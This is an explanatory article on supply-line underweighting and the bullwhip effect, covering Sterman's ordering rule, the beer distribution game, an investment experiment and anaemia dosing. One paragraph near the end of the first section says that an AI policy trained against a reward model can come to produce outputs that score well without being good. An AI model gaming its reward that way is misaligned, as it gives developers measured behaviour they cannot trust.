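# Supply-line underweighting and the bullwhip effect in human-managed delayed systems

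## Stocks, delays and corrections already on the way

Supply-line underweighting means giving too little weight to corrections that are already on the way. For example, a manager notices a shortage and orders more stock. The order takes time to arrive, so the shortage is still there the next week, and the manager orders again to fill a gap that the first order would have closed. When both orders arrive, the shortage becomes a surplus. Management researchers have studied the error mainly in supply chains, where it contributes to the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in what customers buy grow into large swings in factory orders. The best-known evidence comes from the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain in which four people each run one stage. The error can also occur in the many situations outside supply chains where people try to keep a quantity steady but see the results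 of their actions only after a delay.

The standard illustration is a restaurant meal. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Sterman (1987) imagined a diner who orders dinner whenever they are hungry. The kitchen needs time, so the diner is still hungry when the waiter next passes, and orders again. By the time the first plate arrives and the ordering stops, a series of unwanted dinners is on its way. Sterman contrasts this with hammering a nail, where the same kind of routine (if the nail sticks out, hit it) works very well because each blow takes effect at once. Nobody really orders dinner like the imaginary diner, but plenty of people have burned a meal on an electric range because the hot coil kept heating the pan after they had turned the burner off. Sterman calls it an empirical question whether people allow for what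 is already on the way in a given situation.

The *stock* is the quantity that a manager tries to hold at a target. For a firm, it is the inventory on hand minus unfilled customer orders, so it can be negative; for the diner, it is the food in the stomach. The *supply line* is everything the manager has ordered or set in motion that has not yet arrived or taken effect. The *acquisition delay* is the time between placing an order and its effect on the stock. A longer delay requires a larger supply line to keep the stock steady. A retailer who wants 1,000 units a week from a supplier with a six-week delivery time needs 6,000 units on order at all times. The diner watches the stock but would do better to watch the *inventory position*, which is the stock plus the supply line.

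### The ordering rule

Sterman put the decision into a formula, which later researchers have used to measure how far people allow for the supply line:

O = max(0, expected demand + α(S′ − S − β·SL))

O is the order for the current period, say a week. The "max(0, …)" keeps the order from falling below zero, because a manager can rarely place a negative order. Expected demand is her forecast of what will leave the stock, and ordering that much replaces what she expects to lose. Sterman assumes she makes the forecast by moving last week's forecast part of the way towards what customers actually ordered.

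The rest of the formula is the correction. S is the current stock and SL is the current supply line. S′ is the stock she wants plus β times the supply line she thinks she needs. The bracket therefore equals the gap between desired and actual stock, plus β times the gap between desired and actual supply line. When both match her targets, the bracket is zero and she orders only what she expects to sell.

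The adjustment fraction, α, is the share of the gap that she orders each week. At α = 1 she tries to close the whole gap at once, and at α = 0.1 she orders a tenth of it and looks again next week. The supply-line weight, β, is the share of the supply line that she counts, from everything on order at β = 1 to nothing at β = 0, where she forgets each order until it arrives, as the diner does. Supply-line underweighting means ordering with β below 1. Sterman expected most people to do this because the supply line, unlike the stock, is not in plain view and does not directly determine costs.

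The formula can describe people who never do this arithmetic. Sterman treats it as a case of anchoring and adjustment, a habit of judgment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described. People start from a familiar number, here the usual level of sales, and shift it up or down for whatever else seems to matter. With α = 1, β = 1 and a steady forecast, the formula becomes the textbook *order-up-to rule*, under which each period's order brings the inventory position back to a fixed target. The default in *deepbullwhip*, an open-source supply-chain simulation package (Arief, 2026), is a version of this rule whose target moves with the forecast.

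### A worked example

Suppose a shop sells exactly 10 units a week and its supplier takes four weeks to deliver. The manager correctly expects to sell 10 each week. Her normal orders of 10 are always on the way, but the combined target already allows for them, so only the extra orders matter. In week 1, the stock is 8 units below target. She corrects half of any gap each week (α = 0.5).

Suppose first that β = 0. In week 1 she sees a shortage of 8 and orders 4 units on top of the usual 10. None of the extra units can arrive before week 5, so in weeks 2, 3 and 4 she sees the same shortage of 8 and again orders 4 extra units each week. By the end of week 4 she has ordered 16 extra units to fill a gap of 8.

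With β = 0.34, the average that Sterman estimated for players of the beer game, she allows for about a third of what is on order. Her extra orders are 4, 3.3, 2.8 and 2.3, about 12.4 in all, which is better but still half as much again as she needs. With β = 1, she subtracts everything on order from the gap before taking half of it, so her extra orders are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and their total approaches 8.

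People find the next part of the β = 0 case hard to foresee. The first 4 extra units arrive in week 5. The shortage is now 4, so she orders another 2. In week 6 the stock is exactly on target, but 10 extra units are still on the way: 4 from week 3, 4 from week 4 and 2 from week 5. A manager who looks only at the stock would miss them and think the problem solved. The extra units arrive over the next three weeks and leave her with a surplus of 10. Meanwhile, she has begun to order less than usual. These cuts also take four weeks to show, so she makes the same mistake in the other direction and keeps cutting. By week 13 the stock is only 1 unit below target, but 11 units' worth of cuts have yet to take effect, and in week 16 she is 12 units short.

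The table follows the stock in all three cases, as units above (+) or below (−) target.

| Week | β = 0 | β = 0.34 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| 5 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 7 | +4 | +2.1 | −1 |
| 9 | +10 | +4.9 | −0.3 |
| 12 | +4 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 16 | −12 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 23 | +14.3 | +1.2 | 0 |

After one lost delivery, the β = 0 manager's stock swings more widely with each cycle until the surplus passes 20 units, when the correction cancels her whole normal order and she cannot cut any further. With β = 0.34 the stock also overshoots, but the swings fade.

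Whether the swings grow or fade depends on how hard she corrects. Write x for the distance between stock and target. With β = 0, the stock next week is the stock this week plus a correction based on the stock three weeks ago:

x(n+1) = x(n) − α·x(n−3)

The same type of equation appears in the study of wildlife harvesting, where managers set quotas from out-of-date population counts. Lawson and Braverman (2022), in *Optimality and Sustainability of Delayed Impulsive Harvesting*, quote the exact stability condition: with a lag of k ≥ 2 periods, disturbances die out only if the multiplier (here α) is below 2·cos(kπ/(2k+1)). For the shop, k is 3, so the limit is 2·cos(3π/7), or about 0.445. The manager's α of 0.5 is just above this limit, so her swings grow slowly, whereas at 0.4 they would shrink.

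The limit falls quickly as the delay gets longer. With an eight-week delivery time, it would be about 0.21. A manager below the limit can still overshoot, though by less each time. To avoid overshooting while ignoring the supply line, the shop's manager would have to keep α at or below 27/256, roughly 0.105, closing at most about a tenth of the gap each week. Shortages would then last much longer.

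With β = 1, she can correct as fast as she likes, up to α = 1, without causing swings. Each extra order raises the inventory position as soon as she places it, so the gap she responds to shrinks by the fraction α every week, however long delivery takes.

The example is kinder than most real situations. Demand never moves, and the supplier always delivers in full and on time.

### From one manager to a chain

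In the β = 0 case, the shop's customers bought 10 units every week, but the supplier received orders for 14 units a week for four weeks, then 12, 10, 8, 6 and 5, and by week 16 the orders had climbed to 16. To the supplier, this looks like strongly cyclical demand. A supplier who plans for such a cycle, and who also underweights the supply line, will place orders with the factory that swing even more widely.

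The bullwhip effect is this growth in the variability of orders from one stage of a supply chain to the next, moving away from the final customer. Its usual measure is the *amplification ratio*, which is the variance of the orders a stage places divided by the variance of the orders it receives. A stage with a ratio of 1 passes on as much variation as it receives, and a stage with a higher ratio adds some. Variance is an average of squared distances from the mean, so a stage that doubles every swing has a ratio of 4. The ratios multiply along the chain, so in Arief's example, four stages with a ratio of 3 each make the variance of orders at the far end 81 times that of final demand.

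The ratio is undefined for the shop, where customer demand had zero variance and all the variation in orders came from the manager. It also doesn't measure cost. Arief cites work by Chen and Lee which found that the ratio can be uninformative about a chain's financial performance unless one also knows details such as the delays and how often managers decide.

A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) describes a factory that makes and sells 10,000 units a week and wants to keep a fixed inventory. Customers suddenly start to order 11,000 a week. Production takes four weeks to respond, so the inventory falls by 1,000 units a week for four weeks. Raising production to 11,000 would stop the loss but leave the inventory permanently 4,000 units short. To rebuild it, the factory has to make more than it sells for a while, for instance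 12,000 a week for four weeks. A rise of 1,000 in weekly demand therefore leads to a temporary rise of 2,000 in weekly production.

This is simple accounting, but many people miss it. Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave the problem to 225 MBA and other graduate students at MIT and asked them to sketch what production would do. Only 44% drew production rising above customer orders at any point. In all, 89% drew an impossible path, in which production either never exceeded orders or exceeded them by the wrong amount to replace the lost inventory.

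A fixed order-up-to rule avoids the amplification because each week's order replaces exactly what customers took, so the amplification ratio is 1. But after a lasting rise in demand, stock settles at a lower level because more of the fixed inventory position is in transit. A manager who raises the target to compensate amplifies demand again, though doing so may be rational.

Whether a system oscillates depends on how its managers treat the supply line. Sterman simulated a manufacturer with an eight-week production delay whose managers follow rules of thumb but fully count the goods in production. When customer orders jumped by 20%, the number of units the firm started each week rose more than 42% above its old level within about four weeks, then fell smoothly to the new level of demand without oscillating. Sterman concludes that a system like this oscillates only if managers at least partly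 ignore the delay and keep correcting after enough corrections are in the pipeline. The shop example is consistent with this, except that someone who corrects very slowly can ignore the delay without causing oscillation.

### Forrester's factories, and other delayed systems

Economists had noticed these swings long before anyone modeled them. Early in the twentieth century the French economist Albert Aftalion, whom Sterman quotes at length, compared the business cycle to heating a cold room. Someone without experience keeps adding coal to the fire because the thermometer has not moved, and the heat becomes unbearable when all the coal catches. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) traces discussion of the bullwhip effect in economics to a 1924 work by Mitchell and dates the name to 1997.

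Jay Forrester was the first to derive the effect from a company's own ordering policies. He was an engineer who had worked on feedback controls for radar antennae and gun mounts during the Second World War, and he joined MIT's new management school in 1956. People often cite his book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) as the source, but Lane (2022) points out in *Fons et origo* that Forrester's 1958 article in *Harvard Business Review* has the better claim to being the source.

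In *The beginning of system dynamics*, adapted from a 1989 speech, Forrester recalled that General Electric's managers could not explain the swings at their household appliance plants, which ran three or four shifts at some times and within a few years were laying off half the workforce. Forrester was not wholly convinced by the easy explanation, business cycles. After learning how the company decided on hiring and inventory, he made columns on a notebook page for inventories, employees and orders, and worked out week by week what those decisions would lead to. He found that employment could swing even if incoming orders stayed constant, just as the shop manager's orders do.

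Kleiner, in *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System*, gives figures for the whole distribution chain. When retail sales rose by 10%, retailers still waiting for deliveries ordered more than they needed, the wholesalers and distributors above them did the same, and factory orders jumped by 51%. After about six months the goods had all arrived and the shops had too many appliances, so they cut their orders, and production eventually fell to 3% below its starting level. These percentages measure the height of the swings, so they can't be compared with ratios of variances. By Kleiner's account, Forrester suggested removing a level of distributors or reacting more slowly to surges in orders. Reacting more slowly means a lower α, and the stability limit in the shop example shows why that would help managers who ignore their supply line.

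When Forrester's book came out in 1961, MIT publicised the case of a company whose employment, inventory and unfilled orders fluctuated extremely even though demand was fairly steady. According to MIT's news release, the fluctuations came chiefly from interactions among the company's own policies, and new policies based on Forrester's approach cut the swings in employment and production to about a third of their former size. The release is weak evidence for the size of that improvement, because MIT was announcing its own professor's book. The diagnosis has held up better, and it went against what most managers believed. Forrester wrote in the book that ordinary manufacturing and distribution practices can cause disturbances "often blamed on conditions outside the company".

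The ordering rule is not specific to goods. Sterman lists hog farming, commercial property, hotel showers and social drinking among the systems with the same structure. In social drinking, the supply line is the alcohol still in the stomach.

The training of AI systems may be another example of a process with delayed corrections. Developers train a *reward model* on human judgments of an AI system's outputs so that it can score new outputs automatically, then train the system itself, called the *policy*, to score well. As the policy changes, it starts to produce outputs unlike the ones people judged, including some that score well without being good, so teams gather new judgments and retrain the reward model. A change to the labels, the guidelines or the reward model takes time to show in the policy's measured behaviour. Until then, the change is a pending correction, and a team that looks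 only at current behaviour could easily correct the same fault twice.

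## The beer game experiment of 1989

The beer game is a good test of whether people account for beer they have ordered but not yet received, because players write down every order and the undelivered beer sits on a board in front of them. Sterman collected records of the game over four years and described the results in a 1987 working paper. He published a version in *Management Science* in 1989.

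The game was about thirty years old by 1989. Martinez-Moyano (2024), in *History of the Beer Game*, traces it to Forrester's work on the General Electric appliance plants. MIT used a three-stage version as a class exercise in 1958 and had a four-player version with cards by 1961. A 1969 version added costs. Beer became the product in 1973, though some classes later in that decade used books instead. Sterman gave the game its present name, the Beer Distribution Game, in 1984.

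### How to run the game

Four players each run one stage of a beer supply chain. The retailer sells to customers and orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory, which brews the beer. Each player pays $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1.00 a week for every case they owe but cannot ship. The team with the lowest total cost wins.

Chips or pennies stand for cases of beer. Each pair of neighbours has two boxes between them for order slips, which move towards the factory, and two for shipments, which move towards the customer. The factory has one box for its production request and two for beer in production. At the start, each player has 12 cases in stock, each shipping and production box holds 4 cases, and each order slip is for 4. Customer orders come from a face-down deck of cards that only the retailer sees. They are 4 cases a week for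 the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

A leader calls out the steps so that everyone moves together. In the standard instructions that Martinez-Moyano reproduces, each week goes roughly as follows:

1. Take the beer from the nearer shipping box into stock and move the beer in the farther box forward. The factory does the same with its production boxes.
2. Read the incoming order and ship as much as the stock allows, including anything still owed from earlier weeks.
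3. Write down the stock, or the backlog if there is one.
4. Move the order slips one box towards the supplier. The factory turns last week's production request into beer and puts it in the first production box.
5. Decide how much to order, record the number and put the slip face down in the order box.

The wholesaler ships a retailer's week 5 order in week 7, and the beer arrives in week 9. The acquisition delay is four weeks for everyone except the factory, which waits three. If the supplier has run out, the beer takes longer, and ordering more doesn't speed it up. The factory avoids this extra delay because it can brew any amount.

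Players may not talk to each other about the game. This ban never worked perfectly in Sterman's sessions, since players sat side by side, could see each other's stock and tended to get noisy. Each player put $1 into a pot for the winning team. Everyone ordered 4 cases a week until week 4, when they could start choosing their own orders. The leader answered questions about the rules but not about strategy or demand. He told players that the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody would run down their stock as the end approached. Each session took about 90 minutes, plus a debriefing. Groups without a board can now play a multiplayer version, the *MIT Sloan Beer Game Online*.

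### What the players did

Sterman began with 48 games and 192 players, who included MIT undergraduates, MBA and doctoral students, executives on short courses and senior executives of a major computer firm. Players kept their accounts by hand, so he checked the numbers with a computer model of the game and dropped any game in which a player's records were off by more than a few cases a week for more than a few weeks. That left 11 games and 44 players.

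Sterman checked whether discarding more than three quarters of the games had distorted the results. He found that the most extreme and expensive games were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the players he kept were probably a little better than average, and the full sample would have looked somewhat worse.

Customer orders rose once, by 4 cases a week, but the players' orders surged and then slumped. The retailer's stock fell first, followed by the others' in turn, and players who ran short ordered more. On average, retailers' orders peaked in week 16 and factories' orders peaked in week 20, at 32 cases a week. Backlogs were deepest between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer arrived, and stock rose far above its starting level. Sterman recalled in his 2015 chapter that players then cut their orders, often to zero for long periods.

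The table gives averages over the 11 games. Negative stock is a backlog.

| | Peak weekly order | Variance of orders | Lowest stock | Highest stock | Cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 1.6 | | | | |
| Retailer | 15 | 13 | −25 | 20 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 23 | −46 | 41 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 | −45 | 49 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 72 | −23 | 50 | $380 | $54 |

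Sterman reports an average cycle length of 21 weeks. This matches the average time stock took to return to its starting level, so it may leave out much of the surplus that followed. The games were too short to show a second cycle.

The variance of factory orders was 5.5 times that of retailers' orders. The amplification ratio, which is the variance of a stage's orders divided by the variance of the orders it received, was about 8 for the retailer and between 1.6 and 2 for each of the other stages. The retailer's ratio is high mainly because customer demand hardly varied, which makes the denominator very small, so it doesn't show that retailers played worst. The factory's stock swung less than the distributor's, which Sterman attributes to the factory's shorter and more reliable delay.

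Sterman's other figures for amplification look inconsistent but probably describe the same data. In the working paper, he puts it at 700%, because factory orders rose by 28 cases while customer orders rose by 4. In the 2015 chapter, where he restates the published results, he calls it a factor of four, apparently because factory orders peaked at 32 cases, four times the customers' 8. The two accounts agree on the number of players, how well the ordering rule fitted and the average supply-line weight.

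The average team paid $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. Sterman found the benchmark by simulating the game with all four stages following the ordering rule and picking the cheapest of a wide range of settings. The cheapest settings were α = 1 and β = 1, as in the order-up-to rule.

Some of the tenfold difference comes from hindsight. The simulated managers had only the information the players had, but Sterman chose their settings to suit the demand that occurred. For example, the cheapest rule never revised its forecast, which worked only because its target happened to suit a demand of 8. A different kind of rule might have cost even less, so the benchmark isn't necessarily the lowest possible cost.

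A cruder benchmark that needs no hindsight is a team whose players simply copy each incoming order and make no corrections. Under the rules above, this team would have paid about $790 over 36 weeks, well under half of what real teams paid. The retailer would have ended up 12 cases short, the wholesaler 8 and the distributor 4, but the real players' corrections cost them far more than these shortages would have. The shortages would have lasted as long as everyone kept copying, though 12 extra cases, brewed once and passed down the chain, would have cleared them all.

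### Estimating how much each player counted

To find out what mistakes led to the players' high costs, Sterman fitted the ordering rule to each player separately. For each week, a computer used the stock, supply line and incoming orders that the player had faced to calculate the order the rule would have produced. It repeated this over a fine grid of values for α, β, the combined target S′ and the speed at which the player revised the forecast. It kept the values that gave the smallest sum of squared errors between the rule's orders and the player's actual orders.

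The rule fitted well, accounting on average for 71% of the variance in a player's orders and for less than half in only six of the 44 cases. The average α was 0.26, so a typical player ordered about a quarter of the gap each week. The average β was 0.34, so a typical player counted about a third of the supply line. Only five players counted more than two thirds of it, and for nine the best-fitting β was exactly zero. For another four the best-fitting α was zero, which means they made no corrections and β has no meaning for them.

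Sterman then ran the game on a computer with the fitted rules in place of the players. Simulated costs averaged about 5% below the real ones because people's orders varied erratically from week to week and the rules' orders did not. Despite this close match on average, the simulations explained only 40% of the variation in cost between players. The overall pattern is easier to reproduce than these individual differences. In the 2015 chapter, Sterman mixed one simulated game with four real ones and challenged readers to identify it. All four simulated players used the average estimates, with a little random noise added.

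The estimates of β for individual players are less reliable than the average. In the rule, β appears only multiplied by α, so the records of a player who barely corrected at all contain little information about β. Sterman could not statistically distinguish β from zero for 15 players, some of whom ignored the supply line while others ordered too erratically to tell. Still, the average of 0.34 doesn't appear to understate how much players considered the supply line. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains*, an analysis of 25 beer games, found no significant sign that players other than the factory took the supply line into account.

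Sterman also tried to work out how much beer the players thought they needed on order. Because S′ is the desired stock plus β times this amount, it should rise with β if players have similar aims, and the slope should give their target for the supply line. The best-fitting line was:

S′ = 13.9 + 8.4β

Players wanted an estimated 13.9 cases in stock, close to the 12 they started with. Sterman concludes that they held on to the number they first saw because they had no way to work out the best stock level. The lowest-cost level was near zero.

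The 8.4 is the implied supply-line target. With a four-week delay, even the original demand of 4 cases a week requires 16 cases on order, and a demand of 8 requires 32. So players seem to have badly underestimated how much beer has to be in transit. This finding is less certain than the one about β, because the regression explains only 9% of the variation in S′. Repeating it on Sterman's published estimates for each player gives the 8.4 a standard error of about 4.4, so a true value of 16 is possible. He also gives the delay as three weeks at one point, which would lower the 16 to 12.

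Players did poorly because of the weights they gave to what they saw, not because of the rule itself. The same rule with better settings produced the benchmark. According to Sterman, people use something like this rule because it is simple and self-correcting and requires no understanding of the whole system.

### The Grizzly and Suds factories

Sterman illustrates the estimates with two factory players, from teams Grizzly and Suds. The Grizzly player had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. Around week 15, the distributor's orders began to climb from 4 cases a week towards 20. The factory ran out of beer and fell behind on orders, and the player ordered about two thirds of the shortfall on top of normal orders.

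Brewing takes three weeks, so the shortfall remained the next week. The player ordered about two thirds of it again, and did the same the week after. By the time the first extra beer arrived, the player had ordered nearly twice what was needed to cover the original shortage. Production requests peaked at 50 cases in weeks 18 and 19, when the backlog was largest.

Then all that beer came in. The distributor had also ordered too much and cut its orders to about 5 cases a week after week 25. The factory's stock rose to 69 cases, and the player finished the game with no way to get rid of it.

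The Suds factory's distributor placed more volatile orders, which peaked at 50 cases in week 20. But the factory player, with an α of 0.35 and a β of 1.05, subtracted all the beer in production from the shortfall and ordered about a third of what was left. The player's orders started to fall while the backlog was still growing, because enough beer to clear it was already on the way.

If both players face the same shortage of 30 cases and sales stay steady, the player using the Grizzly rule orders 19.5 extra cases in each of the three weeks before the first delivery arrives, or 58.5 in all. The player using the Suds rule orders 10.5 extra cases, then 6.6, then 4.2, or about 21 in all. This player leaves the rest of the gap for later weeks, again subtracting what is on order.

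In the actual games, the Grizzly factory's orders rose nearly three times as much as its distributor's. The Suds factory's orders rose only 85% as much as its distributor's, so it damped the swing in orders. These figures compare the heights of the swings, not their variances.

β explains only part of this. The two players faced different distributors, and the Grizzly player also corrected much harder. With β at 0 and α at 0.35, the extra orders in the first three weeks would total 31.5, far fewer than 58.5. The stability formula from the shop example also suggests that α mattered. A manager who ignores a three-week supply line can keep the swings from growing only if α is below about 0.62, and the Grizzly player's α was slightly above that, at 0.65.

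### What the players blamed

Most players were frustrated at the end of the games, and many told Sterman they had felt at the mercy of forces outside their control. The leader then asked them to sketch what they thought customers had ordered throughout the game.

Most players drew customer demand as a wave that rose from 4 cases a week to a peak between 12 and 40, then fell to between 0 and 12. Players in the factory and distributor roles tended to draw the largest waves, and only a small fraction of players suggested that demand had been roughly constant. When the leader revealed the real orders, many were shocked, and some refused to believe it. Sterman shows typical sketches but gives no counts, so this evidence is less precise than the evidence on ordering.

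The players said that customers had led them to order more beer and then stopped buying just as it began to arrive. This belief was understandable for the factory player, who saw only the distributor's orders, which did surge and collapse. But the swings did not begin with the customers, and part of them may even have begun with the factory. When a factory runs out of beer, the distributor has to wait longer, runs short and orders more, which the factory player sees as a surge in demand. Sterman found that few players suggested their own decisions as the cause, and fewer still explained the swings by the delays or by how the stages affected one another.

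Players who blame customers for the swings find it hard to learn from the game because they have no reason to examine their own ordering. When orders swing again in the next game, their explanation seems right. Asked how they could do better, many players wanted better forecasts of customer demand. Forecasts would help a little, but a player who ignores the supply line will order too much even with a perfect one. More practice doesn't help much either. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, Paich and Sterman (1993) had people manage a simulated new product repeatedly. Their average results improved, but they coped no better with markets in which their own decisions had strong knock-on effects.

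People learn to handle delays more easily when the result comes quickly and the cause is obvious. Sterman's examples are adjusting the temperature of a shower and getting a hangover after drinking too much. In business, the consequences can take so long to appear that the manager responsible has already moved to another job.

In the standard debriefing, the leader tries to correct the players' story by putting all the teams' graphs on the wall and asking what they have in common. Different people have produced much the same wave, so the leader can argue that the system's structure caused it. The usual slogan is "structure produces behavior". Martinez-Moyano reports that the management writer Peter Senge, who helped develop the debriefing, worries that players may take this to mean nothing was their fault.

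That lesson would be wrong, because the Suds factory had the same delays as the Grizzly factory but ordered very differently. Senge advised players to remember the beer they have ordered but not yet received, and not to panic. In the ordering rule, that means a higher β and a lower α.

### From one player to a whole market

The game has no breakdowns, strikes, capacity limits or cash constraints, and players must decide quickly. Real managers have more time, more information and computers to help them, but their information is often late or contradictory and they have many other decisions to make. Sterman argues that the comparison holds even if the two tasks aren't equally hard, because in both cases the best order is too difficult to work out, so people fall back on a rule of thumb. The same rule had fitted people's decisions in his earlier one-person investment experiment.

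The game also leaves out most of the reasons a sensible manager might have for amplifying demand. Sterman points out that it has no bulk discounts, price changes or rival customers competing for scarce beer. But players don't know what customers will order, so some may have raised their orders because they reasonably expected demand to keep growing. This can't be the whole explanation, since *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) still found the effect when everyone knew the distribution of demand.

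Sterman himself raises the most important doubt about applying the result to real firms. He writes that it is "not credible that individual managers forget that they have goods on order". Firms have purchasing records. He sees the problem in the real economy as aggregation, because a whole market's supply line is spread over many competitors who don't know each other's plans.

In commercial property, for example, each developer sees a chance to build when offices are scarce and rents are high. Developers know how much they are building themselves but not the total across the market. They keep starting projects while rents stay high, even after enough buildings are under way to cause a glut. Sterman notes that many of the most unstable markets, including farm commodities, machine tools and electronic components, have both long delays and poor information about what others have started.

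The ordering rule makes it possible to put a number on this. Suppose that ten developers all see the same shortage of offices. Each is cautious and careful, starting enough projects in each period to close 5% of the shortage after subtracting everything that they themselves have under construction. Write G for the shortage and SL for the total under construction across all ten. Adding up their decisions gives:

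total new projects = 0.5 × (G − 0.1 × SL)

Together, the ten developers behave like a single manager with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.1. These values are more extreme than the average beer game player's, even though no developer has forgotten anything. With more developers, the market's β falls further.

The same formula can therefore describe two quite different failures. The beer game player has the information but gives it too little weight, while the developer never had it. The obvious remedy for developers is to collect and publish figures on everything under construction, but they might not use them. Sterman notes that in many later experiments people ignored the supply line even when it was prominently displayed. He also thinks that firms tend to see themselves as too small to affect the market, and so pay little attention to how others will respond to the same high prices. As evidence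 that something of this kind happens in practice, Sterman points to American industrial production between 1947 and 1987. Output of materials fluctuated around its trend with a standard deviation of 10%, compared with about 6% for consumer goods. The pattern resembles the one in the game, but we can't tell from national totals how much of it comes from managers who misjudge a supply line and how much from other causes.

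## One person in control: an investment game and anaemia treatment

A beer game player who orders too much may be reacting to partners who order erratically. Researchers call uncertainty about whether others in the chain will order sensibly "coordination risk". Putting one person in charge of the whole system removes this risk, and Sterman did so in an investment experiment. Doctors face a similar task when they treat anaemia in dialysis patients, whose blood takes weeks to respond to a dose.

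### Forty-nine people run an economy

Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, asked 49 people to manage the part of an economy that makes machines and other capital goods. The players included MIT students, many of whom knew a good deal of economics or control theory, as well as professional economists, scientists and several company presidents.

Each turn stood for two years, and the player's only decision was how much new capital to order. A tenth of the sector's capacity wore out every turn. The sector supplied firms that make consumer goods and also itself, because machines are needed to make machines. The player's orders therefore used up some of the capacity they were meant to expand.

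The score was the average gap between what customers wanted and what the sector could make, so lower was better. Too much capacity counted as heavily as too little. At the start, consumer goods firms ordered 450 units a turn, replacements took another 50, and capacity was exactly 500. In the third turn the goods firms raised their orders to 500 and kept them there for the rest of the 36 turns.

Players did not know this rise was coming, but they could see everything else. The screen showed the capital they had ordered but not yet received, and they could view a graph of the whole game so far. They had no time limit.

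Capital normally arrived one turn after the player ordered it, but a shortage lengthened the delay. Suppose the goods firms want 500 units, the player has 150 on order, and the sector can produce 500. It can then fill only 77% of the total demand of 650, so the player gets about 115 units and waits for the other 35. Ordering more to make up for the late units raises total demand, so the sector fills a smaller fraction of each order.

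The task needed only a small change in capacity. Once things settled, the sector had to make 500 units for the goods firms and replace a tenth of its own capacity K:

K = 500 + 0.1K, so K ≈ 556

Capacity also had to exceed this level for a while to clear the unfilled orders. In the best possible response Sterman calculated, capacity peaks at 630 and the sector returns to balance five turns after the rise. Orders jump to as much as 260 units and then stop while the shortage is still severe, because enough capital to end it is already on the way. Most people would find it hard to stop ordering then.

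### The cycles and their causes

In a trial that Sterman describes as typical, the player ordered 150 units in year 4 and 500 in year 10. These orders, added to the backlog, pushed demand to 1,590 units in year 12. Then capacity caught up, the backlog cleared and demand collapsed. The player had already begun to cut orders, but capital ordered earlier kept arriving and took capacity past 1,600, nearly three times what the sector needed. The player ordered nothing and waited 24 years for the surplus to wear out, then let capacity fall too far and set off a second cycle about as large as the first.

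Only four of the 49 players got the sector back into balance before the game ended. The average score was 31 times the best possible score, or about 23 times excluding one disastrous trial. Even the best player scored four times the best possible score. Each player worked alone, so other players' decisions could not explain these results, and consumer demand changed only once.

Sterman fitted participants' orders with a rule like the one he used for the beer game. This version has one weight, α, for the gap in capital and a separate weight for the gap in the supply line, which corresponds to α × β in the earlier formula. The rule accounted for 85% of the variance in orders across all trials. The average weights were 0.55 for capital and 0.40 for the supply line.

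Dividing the second average by the first gives a β of about 0.73, roughly twice the beer game figure. But this ratio is a poor guide to the typical player, because individual supply-line weights ranged from 0 to 4.44 and a few high values can pull up the average. In 27 of the 49 trials, the supply-line weight was zero or statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sterman concludes that most of the players ignored the supply line entirely. This is a little too strong, because some of them may have ordered too erratically to show whether they considered it, as in the beer game.

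Players tended to score worse the more aggressively they corrected the capital gap, and better the more of the supply line they counted. Together the two weights explained 43% of the variation in the logarithm of the scores. When Sterman simulated each player's fitted rule, about a fifth of the rules produced chaos, in which the cycles never settle into a regular pattern. These rules combined strong corrections for capital with weak ones for the supply line.

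Besides ignoring the supply line, players treated demand as if it came entirely from outside, although their own orders affected it. Sterman simulated a player with the average weights and got cycles much like those of the real players. When he removed the effect of the player's orders on demand and delivery times, the same rule brought the system smoothly back to balance. The average player's habits therefore failed in this game because of this second mistake, and would have suited a small firm whose orders hardly affect its customers or suppliers.

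The second cycle shows this other mistake. One player had so much surplus capacity that they ordered nothing for decades of game time. The only demand in those years was the goods firms' 500 units, so the player let capacity fall towards that number, forgetting that the sector would also need capacity for its own replacements. When capacity reached 570, the player ordered 60 units to replace what was about to wear out. That order raised total demand to 560 just as capacity fell to 510, and a new shortage began.

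Researchers have to vary the delay and the feedback independently to separate the two mistakes. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) gave people a stock to control and made their actions also affect the disturbance they were trying to offset. Strengthening this side effect worsened performance, whether it added to the disturbance or reduced it. Diehl could not show that the length of the delay before the side effect mattered, but these were early results. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995), which reported a fuller experiment, found that longer delays and stronger feedback each worsened performance. Delays therefore do harm on their own, but the huge swings in the investment game are due in large part to its feedback and shouldn't be taken as the usual result of ignoring a supply line.

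### Why a dose takes weeks to show

Anaemia treatment has a delay but not this kind of feedback, since prescribing more of the drug doesn't increase a patient's need for red blood cells. Healthy kidneys release erythropoietin, a hormone that maintains the supply of red cells. When the kidneys fail, most patients become anaemic, and since 1988 doctors have treated them with erythropoiesis-stimulating agents, drugs that have the same effect as the hormone. Doctors judge the dose by measuring haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen. Too little haemoglobin leaves patients exhausted, and high levels are associated with heart disease and stroke.

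Rogers, Gallaher and colleagues (2011), in *Individualized Medicine and Biophysical System Dynamics*, describe how a team at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota worked out where the delay comes from. The bone marrow starts more red cells than it needs and many die early, and the drugs keep more of them alive. The team learned this from a haematologist, having first assumed from the drugs' name that the drugs make the marrow start more cells. The surviving cells still have to mature, and the team assumed that the whole passage through the marrow takes 18 days. Once in the blood, red cells live for about 120 days in healthy people and 60 to 100 days in people with kidney failure.

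In inventory terms, haemoglobin is the stock, and the supply line is the cells still in the marrow that earlier doses have kept alive. A haemoglobin test doesn't count these cells, so the doctor has less information than the investment player, who could read the supply line off a screen.

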